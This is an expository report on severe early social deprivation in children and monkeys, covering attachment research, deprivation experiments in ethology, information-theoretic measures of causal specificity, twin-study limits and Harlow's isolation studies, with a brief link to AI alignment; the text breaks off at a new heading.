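# Severe early social deprivation and what human motivation needs from other people

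## The question and the terms it needs

Severe early social deprivation is the near absence of the responsive care and company that a child or young animal normally gets in infancy and early childhood. Children have suffered it mostly in institutions such as orphanages and long-stay hospital wards. A few parents have inflicted it at home by shutting a child away, and experimenters have imposed it on monkeys by raising newborns alone in cages. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby later recalled, in *The role of attachment in personality development and psychopathology*, that clinicians on both sides of the Atlantic began to describe its effects in the late 1930s and early 1940s, mostly independently.

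These cases bear on the old question of which human motives still appear when a child gets food and shelter but almost no responsive company. Hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain presumably need no company. It is much less clear whether such children would come to want one particular person when frightened, care when someone else is hurt, or feel that rules apply to them as well as to others. Researchers cannot answer this by studying ordinary families, because parents who feed their children nearly always talk to them, hold them and scold them too.

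Company is "responsive" when somebody reacts to what the baby does, such as by coming when the baby cries or smiling back when the baby smiles. A baby on a crowded ward may see several adults a day and still have very little responsive company. Institutional care means rearing in a group home by many changing staff, with no stable caregiver. According to *Helping Institutionalised Children through a Trusting Relationship*, a Lithuanian study, it typically lacks an intensive one-to-one relationship with a main caregiver.

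### What deprivation usually comes with

Researchers on childhood adversity distinguish deprivation from threat. *Differential Associations of Deprivation and Threat With Cognitive Control and Fear Conditioning* (Machlin, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines deprivation as the absence of expected cognitive and social inputs, and threat as experiences that reflect harm to the child, such as abuse. A boy whose father beats him may have a grandmother who comforts him, while a baby in a clean, quiet ward may never be hit or comforted. Children in some institutions suffered severe forms of both, which is one reason their histories are hard to interpret.

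That definition of deprivation is wider than social deprivation because it covers both missing conversation and missing toys. Some researchers use an even broader measure. *Mediating mechanisms of the relationship between exposure to deprivation and threat*, which drew on a large cohort of children, uses a family's socioeconomic resources as a proxy for social and cognitive input at home. Large surveys seldom record what happens between parent and child, so the proxy is understandable, but it is risky. According to *Distinct Associations of Threat and Deprivation With Changes in Affective Control*, low socioeconomic status may make missing care more likely without being a direct measure of it. Poor families can still talk a great deal at home. For a question about motives, social deprivation has to mean the lack of company itself.

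The effects of hunger are harder to separate from those of social deprivation. Hospitals of the early twentieth century kept infants in separate cubicles to guard against infection, and the paediatrician Harry Bakwin described the result at Bellevue Hospital in New York in 1942. *The American contribution to attachment theory* (van der Horst, van Rosmalen and van der Veer, 2024) recounts his finding that the infants had a high-calorie diet but gained weight only after they went home. The hospital then encouraged nurses to hold and play with the babies and invited parents to visit. Deaths among infants under one year fell from 30–35% to less than 10%, although the risk of infection had gone up. This is a before-and-after comparison in a single hospital, and other improvements in medicine may account for part of the fall. A plain shortage of food is still an unlikely explanation, but the infants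 may not have eaten all they were offered. *Emotional Deprivation in Children* recounts that the "anaclitic depression" doctors described in hospitalised infants included weight loss along with withdrawal and apathy. A lonely baby can therefore become undernourished even when food is available.

Lack of stimulation may be the hardest accompanying condition to separate from social deprivation, because other people are the most varied thing in a baby's surroundings. Without them, a baby also loses most of the speech, touch, movement and change of scene. An experimenter could in principle give an infant plenty to look at and handle but nobody to respond to it, though orphanages hardly ever provided those conditions.

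### Attachment and the Strange Situation

Attachment is a young child's lasting tie to particular caregivers, whom the child seeks out when distressed. Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, distinguished the disposition to stay close to a caregiver from the behaviour that achieves it, such as crying, smiling or crawling. He thought evolution had favoured the disposition because closeness protected infants from predators and other dangers. *The Emergence of the Disorganized/Disoriented (D) Attachment Classification, 1979–1982* (Duschinsky, 2015) traces how the standard test of attachment grew out of this idea.

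Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who worked with Bowlby, devised that test, the Strange Situation, and reported it on 26 pairs of infants and caregivers in Baltimore. It uses an unfamiliar room and two short separations to cause mild alarm. *Attachment and autism spectrum conditions* describes the sequence. The caregiver brings the child in and lets it play. A stranger enters and tries to make contact. The caregiver leaves, comes back, and leaves again, this time leaving the child alone. The stranger returns, and then the caregiver does. Trained coders watch the video, paying most attention to the two reunions with the caregiver. In *Exploring Associations Between Infant Attachment, Maternal Sensitivity, and Attention to Maternal Emotion Expressions*, they rated each infant on seven-point scales for seeking closeness, holding on to contact, resisting it and avoiding it, and used the ratings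 to classify the infants.

A secure infant uses the caregiver as a base for exploring, protests when she leaves and goes to her when she returns. An avoidant infant shows little distress when she leaves or returns. Ainsworth thought these infants were hiding their distress because their caregivers had rebuffed displays of need, and later heart-rate studies supported her. An ambivalent (or resistant) infant is often upset before the caregiver leaves, and angry and hard to soothe when she returns. In 1986 Mary Main, a former student of Ainsworth's, and Judith Solomon added disorganised attachment, for infants who freeze, show fear of the caregiver, or start towards her and veer away. This behaviour is usually brief, and coders also give every disorganised infant a secondary label from Ainsworth's original set. Solomon told Duschinsky that the category cuts across the other patterns, and that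 readers had wrongly treated it as a fourth pattern of the same kind.

Even a disorganised infant is reacting to somebody who matters to it, but a severely deprived child may have no such person. Some children show so little attachment behaviour that coders cannot classify them. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that this was true of 12.6% of the institutionalised children in the Bucharest trial of foster care. In *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous‐unemotional traits*, coders failed to classify only 3 of 268 infants whom they saw with their mothers, though not necessarily for the same reason. The comparison is rough because the test assumes that a caregiver who matters to the child has just left the room, and the Bucharest researchers had to use each institutionalised child's favourite member of staff.

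Psychiatrists use the term "attachment disorder" for something much rarer than an insecure or disorganised pattern. A child with reactive attachment disorder does not seek care from any caregiver when alarmed. According to *Attachment Goes to Court*, clinicians can give the diagnosis only if the child has received extremely inadequate care and symptoms began between nine months and five years of age. The current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, also requires wider emotional signs, which *Validity of reactive attachment disorder and disinhibited social engagement disorder in adolescence* lists as little responsiveness to others, little positive feeling, and unexplained irritability, sadness or fear. A child with disinhibited social engagement disorder, by contrast, approaches strange adults without wariness, treats them with undue familiarity and will walk off with them.

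The previous edition of the manual treated both as forms of a single disorder. *Disturbances in attachment* points out that the evidence for separating them came mainly from the Bucharest children, who were an unusual sample. Neither disorder is the normal result of bad care. Only a small proportion of children who receive inadequate care develop the disinhibited disorder, according to *Disorders Specifically Associated With Stress in ICD-11*, a guide to the World Health Organization's classification. In that classification, autism rules out both diagnoses because the symptoms overlap. Researchers who saw autism-like symptoms in children from the harshest institutions called them quasi-autism.

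### Empathy, rules and the role of experience

In this report, empathy covers three abilities, and a person can have one without the others. Suppose a toddler sees another child fall and cry. She may become upset herself, which is sharing the feeling. She may want him to feel better and fetch a toy, which is caring about it. And she may grasp that he is crying because he thinks his mother has gone, which is understanding his mind. Psychologists call this last ability theory of mind, the understanding that others have beliefs and intentions of their own. A swindler can be good at this and care very little about his victims. Clinicians measure something close to that lack of care with questionnaires for callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, low concern for others and shallow emotion. A deprived child who fails a test of one of these abilities may therefore still have the others.

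Normative behaviour means learning, following and enforcing a group's rules, and judging acts by them. Following rules is the easiest part to observe and the least informative. A child who keeps quiet only while a nurse is watching may just dislike punishment. But if he objects when another child cheats in a game he is not playing, he is treating the rule as one that applies to everyone.

An innate drive is a built-in tendency to find certain things rewarding or aversive before any learning about them. Few people doubt that babies have some innate drives. The dispute is over how experience affects them. Experience may act as a triggering cause, which lets a trait develop without determining its form, or as an instructive cause, whose particular content determines the form. Speech is a rough example of both, since growing up among speakers of any language allows a child to talk, and growing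 up among speakers of Finnish makes the child talk Finnish. Company might likewise trigger concern for others, determine its form, or do both. Timing also matters. A sensitive period is a span of development when an experience has a larger or more lasting effect than it would have later, so the same year of good care could help an infant a lot and a six-year-old less.

This division between innate drives and experience brought deprived children into debates on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. One approach is to identify the innate drives behind human kindness and build something like them into a machine. A good copy of those drives and a suitable trigger might be enough if the company of other people only triggers what is already present, but if experience supplies part of human values, even an exact copy of the innate part would not be enough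 on its own.

### Spitz, Goldfarb and Bowlby

In 1945 the Hungarian-American psychoanalyst René Spitz described the best-known early study, which compared infants in a foundling home with infants in a prison nursery, where their convicted mothers looked after them. The details here come from van Rosmalen's *From security to attachment* (2015). Wet nurses breastfed the foundlings until the third month. After weaning, each baby shared one nurse with seven others, lay in a cot from which it could see only the ceiling, and had hardly any toys. The foundlings' scores on developmental tests fell, while the nursery babies thrived. A collaborator who kept visiting the home found that a third of the original children had died. Half of the survivors still there, who were between two and four years old, could not eat with a spoon.

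Spitz granted that the physical conditions were worse in the foundling home, but he blamed a perceptual world "emptied of human partners". The foundlings do not seem to have started out behind. McGill University's *The Devastating Effects of Isolation on Social Behaviour* reports that the two groups were at a similar level at four months, and that the foundlings even did better on some tests. But weaning changed their food and their company at the same time, and they were often ill. In 1955 the psychologist Samuel Pinneau went through Spitz's papers and found many errors and inconsistencies, and van Rosmalen advises treating all of Spitz's numbers with caution. The prison nursery infants, who had done better in the comparison, also had problems. In 1949 Spitz and his colleague Katherine Wolf reported that some 100 of 170 infants there rocked themselves, which they attributed to inconsistent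 mothering.

William Goldfarb, a psychologist in New York, had a better design. In papers published between 1943 and 1949, he compared foster children who had spent their first three years in an institution with foster children who had not. Since both groups now lived in families, a difference between them was more likely to date from the early years. The institution had kept each baby in a cubicle, and adults came in only to dress, change or feed it. Goldfarb described the institution group as aggressive, distractible and poor at controlling themselves, with weak ties to other people, and he thought the damage lasted into adolescence. He could not rule out selection, because children were not assigned to the institution at random, and agencies may have found families sooner for the healthier or more appealing babies.

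Bowlby drew on these studies when the World Health Organization asked him in 1950 to report on the mental health of homeless children. After five months of travel and reading, he wrote *Maternal Care and Mental Health* (1951). He concluded that prolonged deprivation of maternal care in early childhood may have grave and far-reaching effects on character, and he compared the importance of mother-love for mental health to that of vitamins and proteins for physical health.

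Bowlby knew that much of the evidence was weak. He wrote that studies that start from disturbed patients and look back include only children who turned out badly and miss those who went through the same thing and developed normally. That objection applied to his own earlier paper on 44 young thieves. He prized follow-up studies for this reason, but his section on them rested almost wholly on Goldfarb. He also admitted that there were far too few comparisons with proper control groups, as *A tale of four countries* (van der Horst, Zetterqvist Nelson and colleagues, 2019) notes. He was persuaded because the findings agreed, and he thought that together they left no doubt. Such agreement is good evidence when studies have different flaws, but these studies largely shared the same ones. In one institution after another, the babies without a mother were also ill, bored and unlikely to be a fair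 sample. Bowlby's notebooks and letters do not show him to be neutral either. He tended to dismiss contrary studies as defective, and when the child psychologist Arnold Gesell pointed out to him that a few children do not succumb, he recorded the remark in his notebook but did not change his view.

The three men disagreed about how timing affected recovery. Spitz suggested that damage done in the first year could never be repaired, and Goldfarb saw children become more resistant to change as they got older. Bowlby was more hopeful about early rescue. Many babies who had spent their first six months in deprived conditions did fairly well after being adopted at six to nine months, which suggested to him that good mothering could greatly reduce the harm if it came early enough.

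The phrase "maternal deprivation" was also a problem because it covered two different experiences. Some of Spitz's prison-nursery babies had known their mothers for months, lost them for up to four months, grieved, and recovered quickly when their mothers returned. The foundlings after weaning had nobody in particular to lose. Grief at a broken tie is a different outcome from the failure to form one, and only the failure bears directly on which motives appear without company. *Maternal deprivation* (1961), a review in the *Psychological Bulletin*, criticized the label for covering a wide variety of circumstances and studies of very uneven method. The World Health Organization issued its own critical reassessment in 1962. The British psychiatrist Michael Rutter began *Maternal Deprivation Reassessed* (1972) by contrasting Bowlby's line about vitamins with the sharply opposed conclusion that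 another reviewer, Lawrence Casler, had drawn from the same field in 1968. More studies of the same design could not have settled that disagreement. Settling it required a comparison of children from the same wards, with the same illnesses and the same bare cots, only some of whom later got a caregiver of their own.

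## What deprivation studies and twin studies can prove

If such a comparison showed that children who got a caregiver became attached to her, while children who stayed on the ward became attached to nobody, researchers would know that having a caregiver made the difference, but not how. She may have taught the children to want her, or she may have supplied something that let an inborn want develop, much as food lets bones grow. Zoologists argued over the same question in the 1950s and 1960s, even though they could raise their animals however they liked.

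### The deprivation experiment

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz helped found ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. He thought an experimenter could find out what an animal inherits by raising it with no chance to learn. Early ethologists called this the deprivation experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* gives the example of a songbird raised from the egg without hearing its own species. If the bird sang the normal song the following spring, early ethologists counted the song as innate.

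The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked the deprivation experiment in 1953. He accepted that inexperienced animals perform complicated behaviour typical of their species. According to Browne, in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, he objected to calling it innate, because all behaviour develops, and in every case that anyone had studied closely, something in the environment could disrupt that development. An animal in a deprivation experiment goes without only particular things. A songbird raised alone still has food, warmth and the sound of its own voice. Hearing itself may matter a good deal, since wild song sparrows responded more strongly to the songs of birds raised in isolation than to the songs of deafened ones. Lehrman concluded that the experiment shows only that the animal did not need whatever the experimenter took away. Niko Tinbergen, who had founded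 ethology with Lorenz, came to agree. By 1963 he held that experimenters could state their result correctly only in negative terms, by naming the part of the environment that had not mattered.

In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, Lorenz (1965) made a partial concession. He stopped calling whole behaviours innate and applied the word to information instead. He argued that a behaviour can fit an animal's surroundings only if the animal has information about them, from either natural selection or its own learning. A male stickleback needs oxygen, food and light to grow into a fish that attacks red-bellied rivals, but none of these carries the information that rivals are red underneath. The experimenter therefore has to withhold only that information. If the fish has never seen a rival and still attacks a dummy that is red below, it must have inherited the information.

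Lorenz was much more careful about interpreting an animal's failure to respond. Senchuk (1986), in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*, quotes his warning that such a failure does not show that the response is normally learned. The experimenter may have withheld "building stones" needed for normal growth, or may not have presented the situation that triggers the behaviour. Not all later critics noticed this warning. Johnston (1988), in *Developmental explanation and the ontogeny of birdsong*, attributes to Lorenz the simpler rule that a behaviour is innate if it survives deprivation and learned if it does not. In his 1965 book, Lorenz accepts the first half of that rule but rejects the second.

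An experiment with rats is a good test of both positions. Lorenz's colleague Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised laboratory rats with no solid objects to handle. He also removed their tails, because rats with nothing else to carry had used their tails as nest material. When he finally gave them nest material, they ran out, grabbed it, carried it back, heaped it in a circle, patted the inner wall smooth and split coarse strands lengthwise. Even in slow-motion film, these movements looked the same as those of experienced rats. But the rats were bad at combining them. They often made the patting movement in empty air, about an inch above a few strips of paper lying flat on the floor, which an experienced rat never does.

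Lorenz's reading is persuasive about the movements, because it is hard to see where a rat that had never held anything could have learned to split a strand. He also granted that the rats had to learn when to use each movement, and in what order. Lehrman's reading is equally sound. The experiment proved that rats do not need practice with objects to develop the movements, but it left open whether they need other experiences, such as grooming themselves. Lorenz and Lehrman disagree about what to call the movements, but they would expect nearly the same result from the next experiment.

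The rats also show how a failure can be misread. In a featureless cage, a rat with no settled sleeping corner had to find out by trial where to put its material. A tin screen about two inches square was enough to guide even a rat's first attempts. An experimenter who used only bare cages might have blamed inexperienced rats' poor building on lack of practice, when part of the trouble was that the cage had no obvious place to build.

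A deprivation experiment can also mislead when the animal develops the behavior despite the deprivation. Senchuk, a philosopher, imagined a chick whose eggshell has red spots on the inside, but only when the temperature outside stays within certain limits. The embryo learns to peck at the spots, and after hatching it pecks at red seeds. An experimenter who kept all seeds away from the hatchling would wrongly conclude that pecking at red things is innate. Senchuk admitted that the example is far-fetched but argued that a possible case is enough to show that the inference can fail.

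His worry is more realistic for children than for chicks. Somebody fed every orphanage child who survived, so none of them went entirely without company. A child who shows some concern for others after three years on a ward may have got it from a few good weeks with one nurse. So when a trait appears despite deprivation, we can conclude that it can develop without most of the usual company, but not that it needs none. A missing trait is even harder to interpret, because the wards withheld so many things that children need to develop at the same time.

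### Triggering and instructive causes

Embryologists had already met this problem in studying how bodies grow. Lorenz pointed out that the outer layer of an early embryo has all the information needed to build a neural tube, the beginning of the brain and spinal cord, and learns only where to build it from neighbouring tissue. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) describes cases in which one protein sets off the formation of an entire body part. Biologists call such a cause permissive, which means the same as triggering. The protein is necessary, but nobody could work out the shape of a limb by studying it.

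When the trigger for a behaviour is missing, an animal can look as if it lacks the motive. Lorenz reports that a turkey hen with her first brood treats anything that moves in the nest as an enemy unless it makes the call of a chick. A hen with normal hearing will mother even a stuffed animal fitted with a small loudspeaker that plays the call. Within a few hours, she has learned what else is typical of her chicks and is ready to brood them even when they are silent. A deaf hen kills all her chicks as soon as they hatch. Someone who had studied only deaf hens might well conclude that turkeys have no maternal behaviour, or that hens learn it from other hens.

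Most of Lorenz's examples are mixed in this way. A newly hatched greylag goose responds to almost anything that answers its distress call with rhythmic sounds, and then becomes fixed on that kind of creature. A gosling that has fixed on humans refuses to follow a goose, yet it does not distinguish a slight young girl from a big old man with a beard. A gosling's early company determines whom it follows, but following itself looks much the same in every gosling. Mating is similar. Greylags inherit the ability to recognize a willing partner's posture, low and stretched out on the water, but they have to learn what a fellow goose looks like. Young geese raised by humans therefore try to mount human swimmers.

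"Is attachment innate?" is a poor question if attachment is built like this. Researchers can make more progress by taking one element at a time, such as the wish to be near somebody when frightened or the choice of whom to be near, and asking what contact with other people contributes to it. Some philosophers have tried to keep the word "innate" by defining an innate psychological trait as a disposition that the environment triggers. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry lists this among four proposals and finds shortcomings in all of them. One difficulty is that triggering and teaching differ by degree. The chick's call starts the hen's mothering, but it also indicates to her which moving things not to attack.

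### Causal specificity

If the difference is one of degree, it should be possible to measure it, using an idea from the philosopher James Woodward. In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) calls a cause specific when changes in it go with correspondingly fine changes in the effect. In the usual example, a radio's on-off switch has two positions and controls only whether there is sound, while its tuning dial has many and controls which station plays.

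Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity* (2015), turned this into a number with the tools of information theory. The starting point is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome, which they measure in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. For a trait T that takes the form t with probability p(t), the entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The specificity of a cause C for the trait is the amount by which uncertainty about T falls when one learns the state of C. This quantity is called mutual information:

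I(Ĉ; T) = H(T) − H(T | Ĉ)

The hat on C means somebody set the cause, as an experimenter would, rather than just observing it. The difference matters for children because appealing babies may attract more care, so care and attachment could be correlated on a ward even if care did nothing to produce attachment.

In a hypothetical experiment, half the infants get responsive care and half do not, and attachment forms with probability 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. Overall, half the infants become attached, so the uncertainty about whether an infant is attached is 1 bit before its condition is known. Once the condition is known, the uncertainty falls to H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. The specificity of care for attachment is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If every infant who got care became attached and none of the others did, the specificity would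 still be only 1 bit, the maximum for a cause with two equally likely states.

Suppose an experimenter places infants at random in eight communities, each with a different rule for sharing food, and every child learns the local rule. Without knowing where a child grew up, all eight rules are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Knowing the community removes all of it. The community's specificity for the sharing rule is therefore 3 bits, nearly six times the score for care and attachment. In this example, care is like the radio's switch and the community is like its dial.

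These numbers don't measure importance. A community could contribute 3 bits by determining which of eight greetings a child uses, while the care that determines whether the child can love anybody contributes half a bit.

Specificity scores also depend on how often each condition occurs. Griffiths and colleagues stress that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states. If only 1 per cent of infants go without care, the score falls from 0.53 bits to about 0.025, even though care works exactly as before and the infants who go without it are no better off.

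A high score also does not prove that the cause supplied the content. A young water flea grows defensive armour if it detects the chemical traces of predators. If half of all ponds have predators and the response is reliable, the traces carry 1 bit of information about the armour, but they do not supply its design. An animal that used eight cues to choose among eight inborn responses would score 3 bits, the same as the children in the eight communities. To tell whether the children were choosing or learning, a researcher would need a ninth community with a newly invented rule. Children should have trouble with that rule if they were choosing from an inborn list, but not if they were learning from the people around them.

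Mutual information also doesn't measure how close the relation between causes and effects is to one-to-one. If there were sixteen communities, each of the eight rules could prevail in two of them. Knowing the community would still provide 3 bits of information about the rule, but knowing the rule would no longer identify the community. Bourrat, in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, offers a second measure, variation of causal information, which adds the uncertainty about the effect given the cause to the uncertainty about the cause given the effect. It is zero for the eight communities and 1 bit for the sixteen. Bourrat proposes using it together with mutual information because the two capture different dimensions of specificity.

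### Three questions for every study

This gives three questions to ask about any study of deprived animals or children. Does the trait fail to appear? Does it return when they have company again? Does its content depend on whose company they had?

Researchers can conclude that a trait is missing only if the child has had a chance to show it. A child on a ward who has no regular caregiver may not seek anyone when frightened, either because the child has no wish to or because there is nobody worth seeking. Like the rats in the bare cage, such a child might behave differently once given what was missing. Researchers can test this by providing one steady adult for a while and watching how the child behaves with her. They also have to say which part of the trait is missing, as with empathy, which consists of three abilities.

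Whether a trait returns, or appears for the first time, once a deprived child has company depends on timing as well as on the kind of cause. A trait that appears within days of a child's arrival in a family was probably close to ready, since there was little time for learning, although Lorenz warned that some conditioning happens almost instantly. A trait that never appears is harder to interpret. Lorenz mentions people with long-standing optical faults in their eyes, whose vision for fine detail stays poor after doctors correct the fault because the nerve cells involved deteriorate without use. Their deficit is permanent even though it doesn't come from missed learning. So when an adopted child still lacks something after ten good years, the cause may be learning that came too late or damage from disuse, and the persistence alone can't show which. The new company may also have been poorer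 than it looked.

To find out whether the content of motivation depends on the company an individual grows up in, researchers need to compare individuals raised in different company. Children from orphanages are of little help here, because they all had too little company. Animal researchers can use cross-fostering, in which adults of another species raise the young. Johnston describes a study in which cross-fostered cockatoos often behaved in ways typical of their own species that they could not have copied from their foster parents. In humans, researchers can study children who move between cultures or compare children who grow up under different rules. Arguments about whether human values come from the genome or from upbringing depend mainly on this question, and a study that shows only that deprived children lack some value does not answer it.

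Different parts of a single trait can depend on experience in different ways. The goslings develop following with almost any responsive companion, and the particular companion determines only what they follow.

Johnston also objects, on all three questions, that researchers who divide behaviour into the innate and the learned tend to treat "experience" as if it meant "learning" and to overlook experiences that shape behaviour without resembling it. Raising an animal in isolation is also a crude way to study experience, because it removes so much at once. Lehrman's alternative was to rear groups of animals whose experiences differ in specified ways for specified periods. Harry Harlow could do this with monkeys, but no one can ethically do it with children, so researchers have to find cases where circumstances have come close to such an experiment.

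### Why twin studies find small effects of the home

Twin studies have often found that the home makes little difference to personality and many other traits. This seems to contradict the idea that company matters so much, because if it did, children from different homes should turn out very different.

The method compares identical twins, who have essentially the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Researchers divide the variation among children into a part that goes with genetic differences (a²), a part that goes with whatever makes children in the same home alike (c²), and a remainder that includes measurement error (e²). The three parts add up to 1. In the simplest model the correlation between identical twins is a² + c², and the correlation between fraternal twins is ½a² + c², so

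c² = 2 × (fraternal correlation) − (identical correlation)

If identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.25, c², the estimated share of variation due to shared environment, is zero. This result is easily misread as showing that parents do not matter.

A twin study's estimate of zero for shared environment means that differences between the homes in the sample did not produce differences between the children in it. It does not show what would happen to a child with no home. Suppose that 1 per cent of children are severely deprived and that deprivation lowers their score on some trait by 2 standard deviations, which puts the average deprived child below about 98 per cent of other children. Lowering the scores of a fraction p of a population by d standard deviations adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance, which here is 0.01 × 0.99 × 4, or about 0.04. The variance among the other children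 is 1, so deprivation explains 0.04 out of 1.04, or just under 4 per cent of the total variance.

If those children are added to the twin study, and if both twins of a pair are deprived together and deprivation does the same harm whatever their genes, the correlation rises from 0.50 to about 0.52 for identical twins and from 0.25 to about 0.28 for fraternal twins. The estimate of c² rises from zero to about 0.04, which sampling error could easily hide in a study of modest size. If the sample leaves deprived children out, deprivation explains none of the variation in it. Most twin samples probably include almost no deprived children, because researchers usually find twins through parents who agree to take part, and a child in an orphanage has no parent there to agree.

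The table shows what happens to both measures as deprivation becomes more common. The harm to each deprived child is the same in every row.

| Share of children deprived | Share of variance explained (loss of 2 standard deviations) | Specificity of care for attachment (0.9 with care, 0.1 without) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
| 1% | 4% | 0.025 bits |
| 10% | 26% | 0.21 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0.53 bits |

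Heritability estimates also change with the population and its environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every trait has a heritability of zero in a population of clones, and that giving all children equal access to education would raise the heritability of IQ. Neither change would make IQ more or less innate in a particular child. Researchers also cannot apply a heritability estimate from one range of environments to another when a gene's effect depends on the environment. The entry's example is a gene for an enzyme that works only below a certain temperature, so people with and without the gene differ in the cold but not in the heat. Similarly, a baby who smiles a lot ordinarily gets more attention, so an inherited difference in sociability can grow. On a ward where nobody responds to smiles, the same difference may have no effect.

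Twin studies, too, can miss instructive causes. If a researcher recruits twins from only one of the eight communities, every child will follow the same sharing rule. There is then no variation to divide between genes and homes, and the results do not show the 3 bits that the children got from their community.

In 1992 the American psychologist Sandra Scarr made the best-known case that ordinary differences between families have little effect on how children develop, and argued that parents need only be good enough. She limited the claim to families within a normal range and excluded neglect and abuse, so her view is consistent with a large effect of severe deprivation.

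Diana Baumrind, who studied parenting styles, replied in 1993 that the average expectable environment is not good enough. She argued that homes free of abuse and poverty still differ in how well they help children develop, and that parents who credit genes for how their children turn out may stop trying. Twin studies are weaker evidence against her than they look, because their estimates of the shared home's effect do not include the effects of treating two siblings differently, or of the same strictness helping one child and harming the other.

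Scarr and Baumrind disagree about the shape of the curve that relates care to outcome. For Scarr it rises steeply at the bottom and then goes nearly flat, while for Baumrind it keeps rising through the ordinary range. Studies of severe deprivation compare children who had the worst care with children whose care was somewhere in the middle. Both curves predict a large gap between these groups, so such studies cannot show that a warm home is better for a child than an adequate one. Twin studies mostly sample the middle and the top, so they cannot show that a child could do without company. Researchers could find where the curve bends only by studying children whose care falls between severe deprivation and the ordinary range, such as those with kind but constantly changing staff.

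## Monkeys raised alone

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, could separate the effects of hunger, illness and loneliness, which orphanage studies had not done. He worked with rhesus monkeys, which grow up four or five times faster than children, and took many of them from their mothers within hours of birth. He chose what each infant would have in place of a mother and watched what kind of adult it became.

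### Cloth and wire mothers

Harlow began by asking why infants love their mothers. He wrote in *Nature of love* (1958) that most psychologists and sociologists thought only drives such as hunger, thirst, pain and sex were basic, and that an infant learned to love its mother because she relieved them. He gave eight newborn monkeys two artificial mothers each, one of bare wire and one covered in terry cloth. Four of the infants got their milk from the wire mother but spent most of the day on the cloth one, which is hard to explain if infants learn to love whoever feeds them.

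The infants also treated the cloth mother as a refuge. In *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959), Harlow describes frightening them with a mechanical teddy bear that moved forward beating a drum. They ran to the cloth mother even if the wire one had fed them, and this preference grew stronger with time. *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments*, a University of Oregon summary, reports that infants with only a wire mother did not run to her but threw themselves on the floor, clutched themselves, rocked and screamed.

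Punishment did not drive the infants away either. *Induced Psychopathology in Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1970) describes cloth mothers that blasted the infant with compressed air, shook it until its teeth rattled, or pushed out brass spikes. The infants clung more tightly or, when the spikes came out, waited for them to go back in and then returned.

A rhesus infant can come to want one particular object when frightened, even if the object never feeds or responds to it. This desire is a large part of attachment, and it requires little from the other party. Experience determines which object the infant runs to, much as a gosling's early company determines whom it follows.

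### Three, six and twelve months in the chamber

The Wisconsin laboratory housed many of its monkeys in partial isolation, in bare wire cages where they could see and hear other monkeys but not touch them. Harlow and Suomi recall that Bowlby visited while they were trying and failing to make infants disturbed by using punishing surrogates. After looking at the caged monkeys, he asked why they were bothering, since they already had more disturbed monkeys than anyone had ever seen. After several years alone, some of the caged monkeys stared vacantly. Sometimes a monkey's arm would rise as if it belonged to somebody else, and the monkey would jump with fright when it noticed. Others bit their own arms and legs, occasionally down to the bone.

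In *Total social isolation in monkeys* (1965), Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow put each infant into a closed steel chamber a few hours after birth and left it there for three, six or twelve months without contact with any other animal or person. An unsigned summary of the paper, Knowt's *Total Social Isolation in Monkeys Study Notes*, describes constant light and a steady 70-decibel noise that masked outside sounds. Six monkeys spent three months in the chamber, and the groups that stayed longer seem to have been no larger. The experimenters then put pairs of isolated monkeys into a playroom with pairs of normal monkeys of the same age and scored how often they played, explored, threatened and showed fear.

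The monkeys that came out of isolation after three months were in a state of shock, clutching themselves and rocking. One refused to eat and died within days, and the experimenters kept another alive by force-feeding it. The survivors recovered within about a month and then played normally with other infants.

After six months of isolation, the damage was much greater. *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) describes eight months of playroom tests in which these isolates did worse than normal monkeys on nearly every measure. They explored little, hardly ever approached another monkey, and spent much of their time rigid or huddled. The normal monkeys often attacked them without provocation. From about the fifth month of testing, the isolates began to play clumsily with each other and to threaten each other, though they never threatened the normal monkeys.

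Monkeys isolated for twelve months did not show even the simplest kind of play, which is little more than running and climbing. The experimenters had to stop the test after ten weeks because the normal yearlings were injuring the isolates, which did not defend themselves.

Years later, as they approached puberty, eight isolates from the six- and twelve-month conditions met unfamiliar adults, age-mates and juveniles. They were still more fearful and aggressive than eight normal monkeys, and they played less. The six-month isolates physically attacked the strangers, while the twelve-month isolates often threatened to attack but did not, and showed almost no friendly behaviour.

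Isolates also attacked the wrong targets. McKinney, Suomi and Harlow (1975), in *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates*, report that an adult isolate will readily attack a newborn or a dominant adult male, which normal monkeys rarely do. Knowing whom one may attack is perhaps the closest a monkey comes to knowing a rule, but the isolates' mistakes are weak evidence about rules, because a normal monkey may leave a large male alone out of fear and a newborn alone because its mother is nearby. The mistakes do show that monkeys raised alone develop aggression without the restraint and judgement that normally go with it.

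By the 1970s, several experiments had found that monkeys raised in isolation matched normally reared monkeys on all but complex learning tasks, according to *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey* (Strongin, Gluck and Frank, 1977).

### Reading another monkey's face

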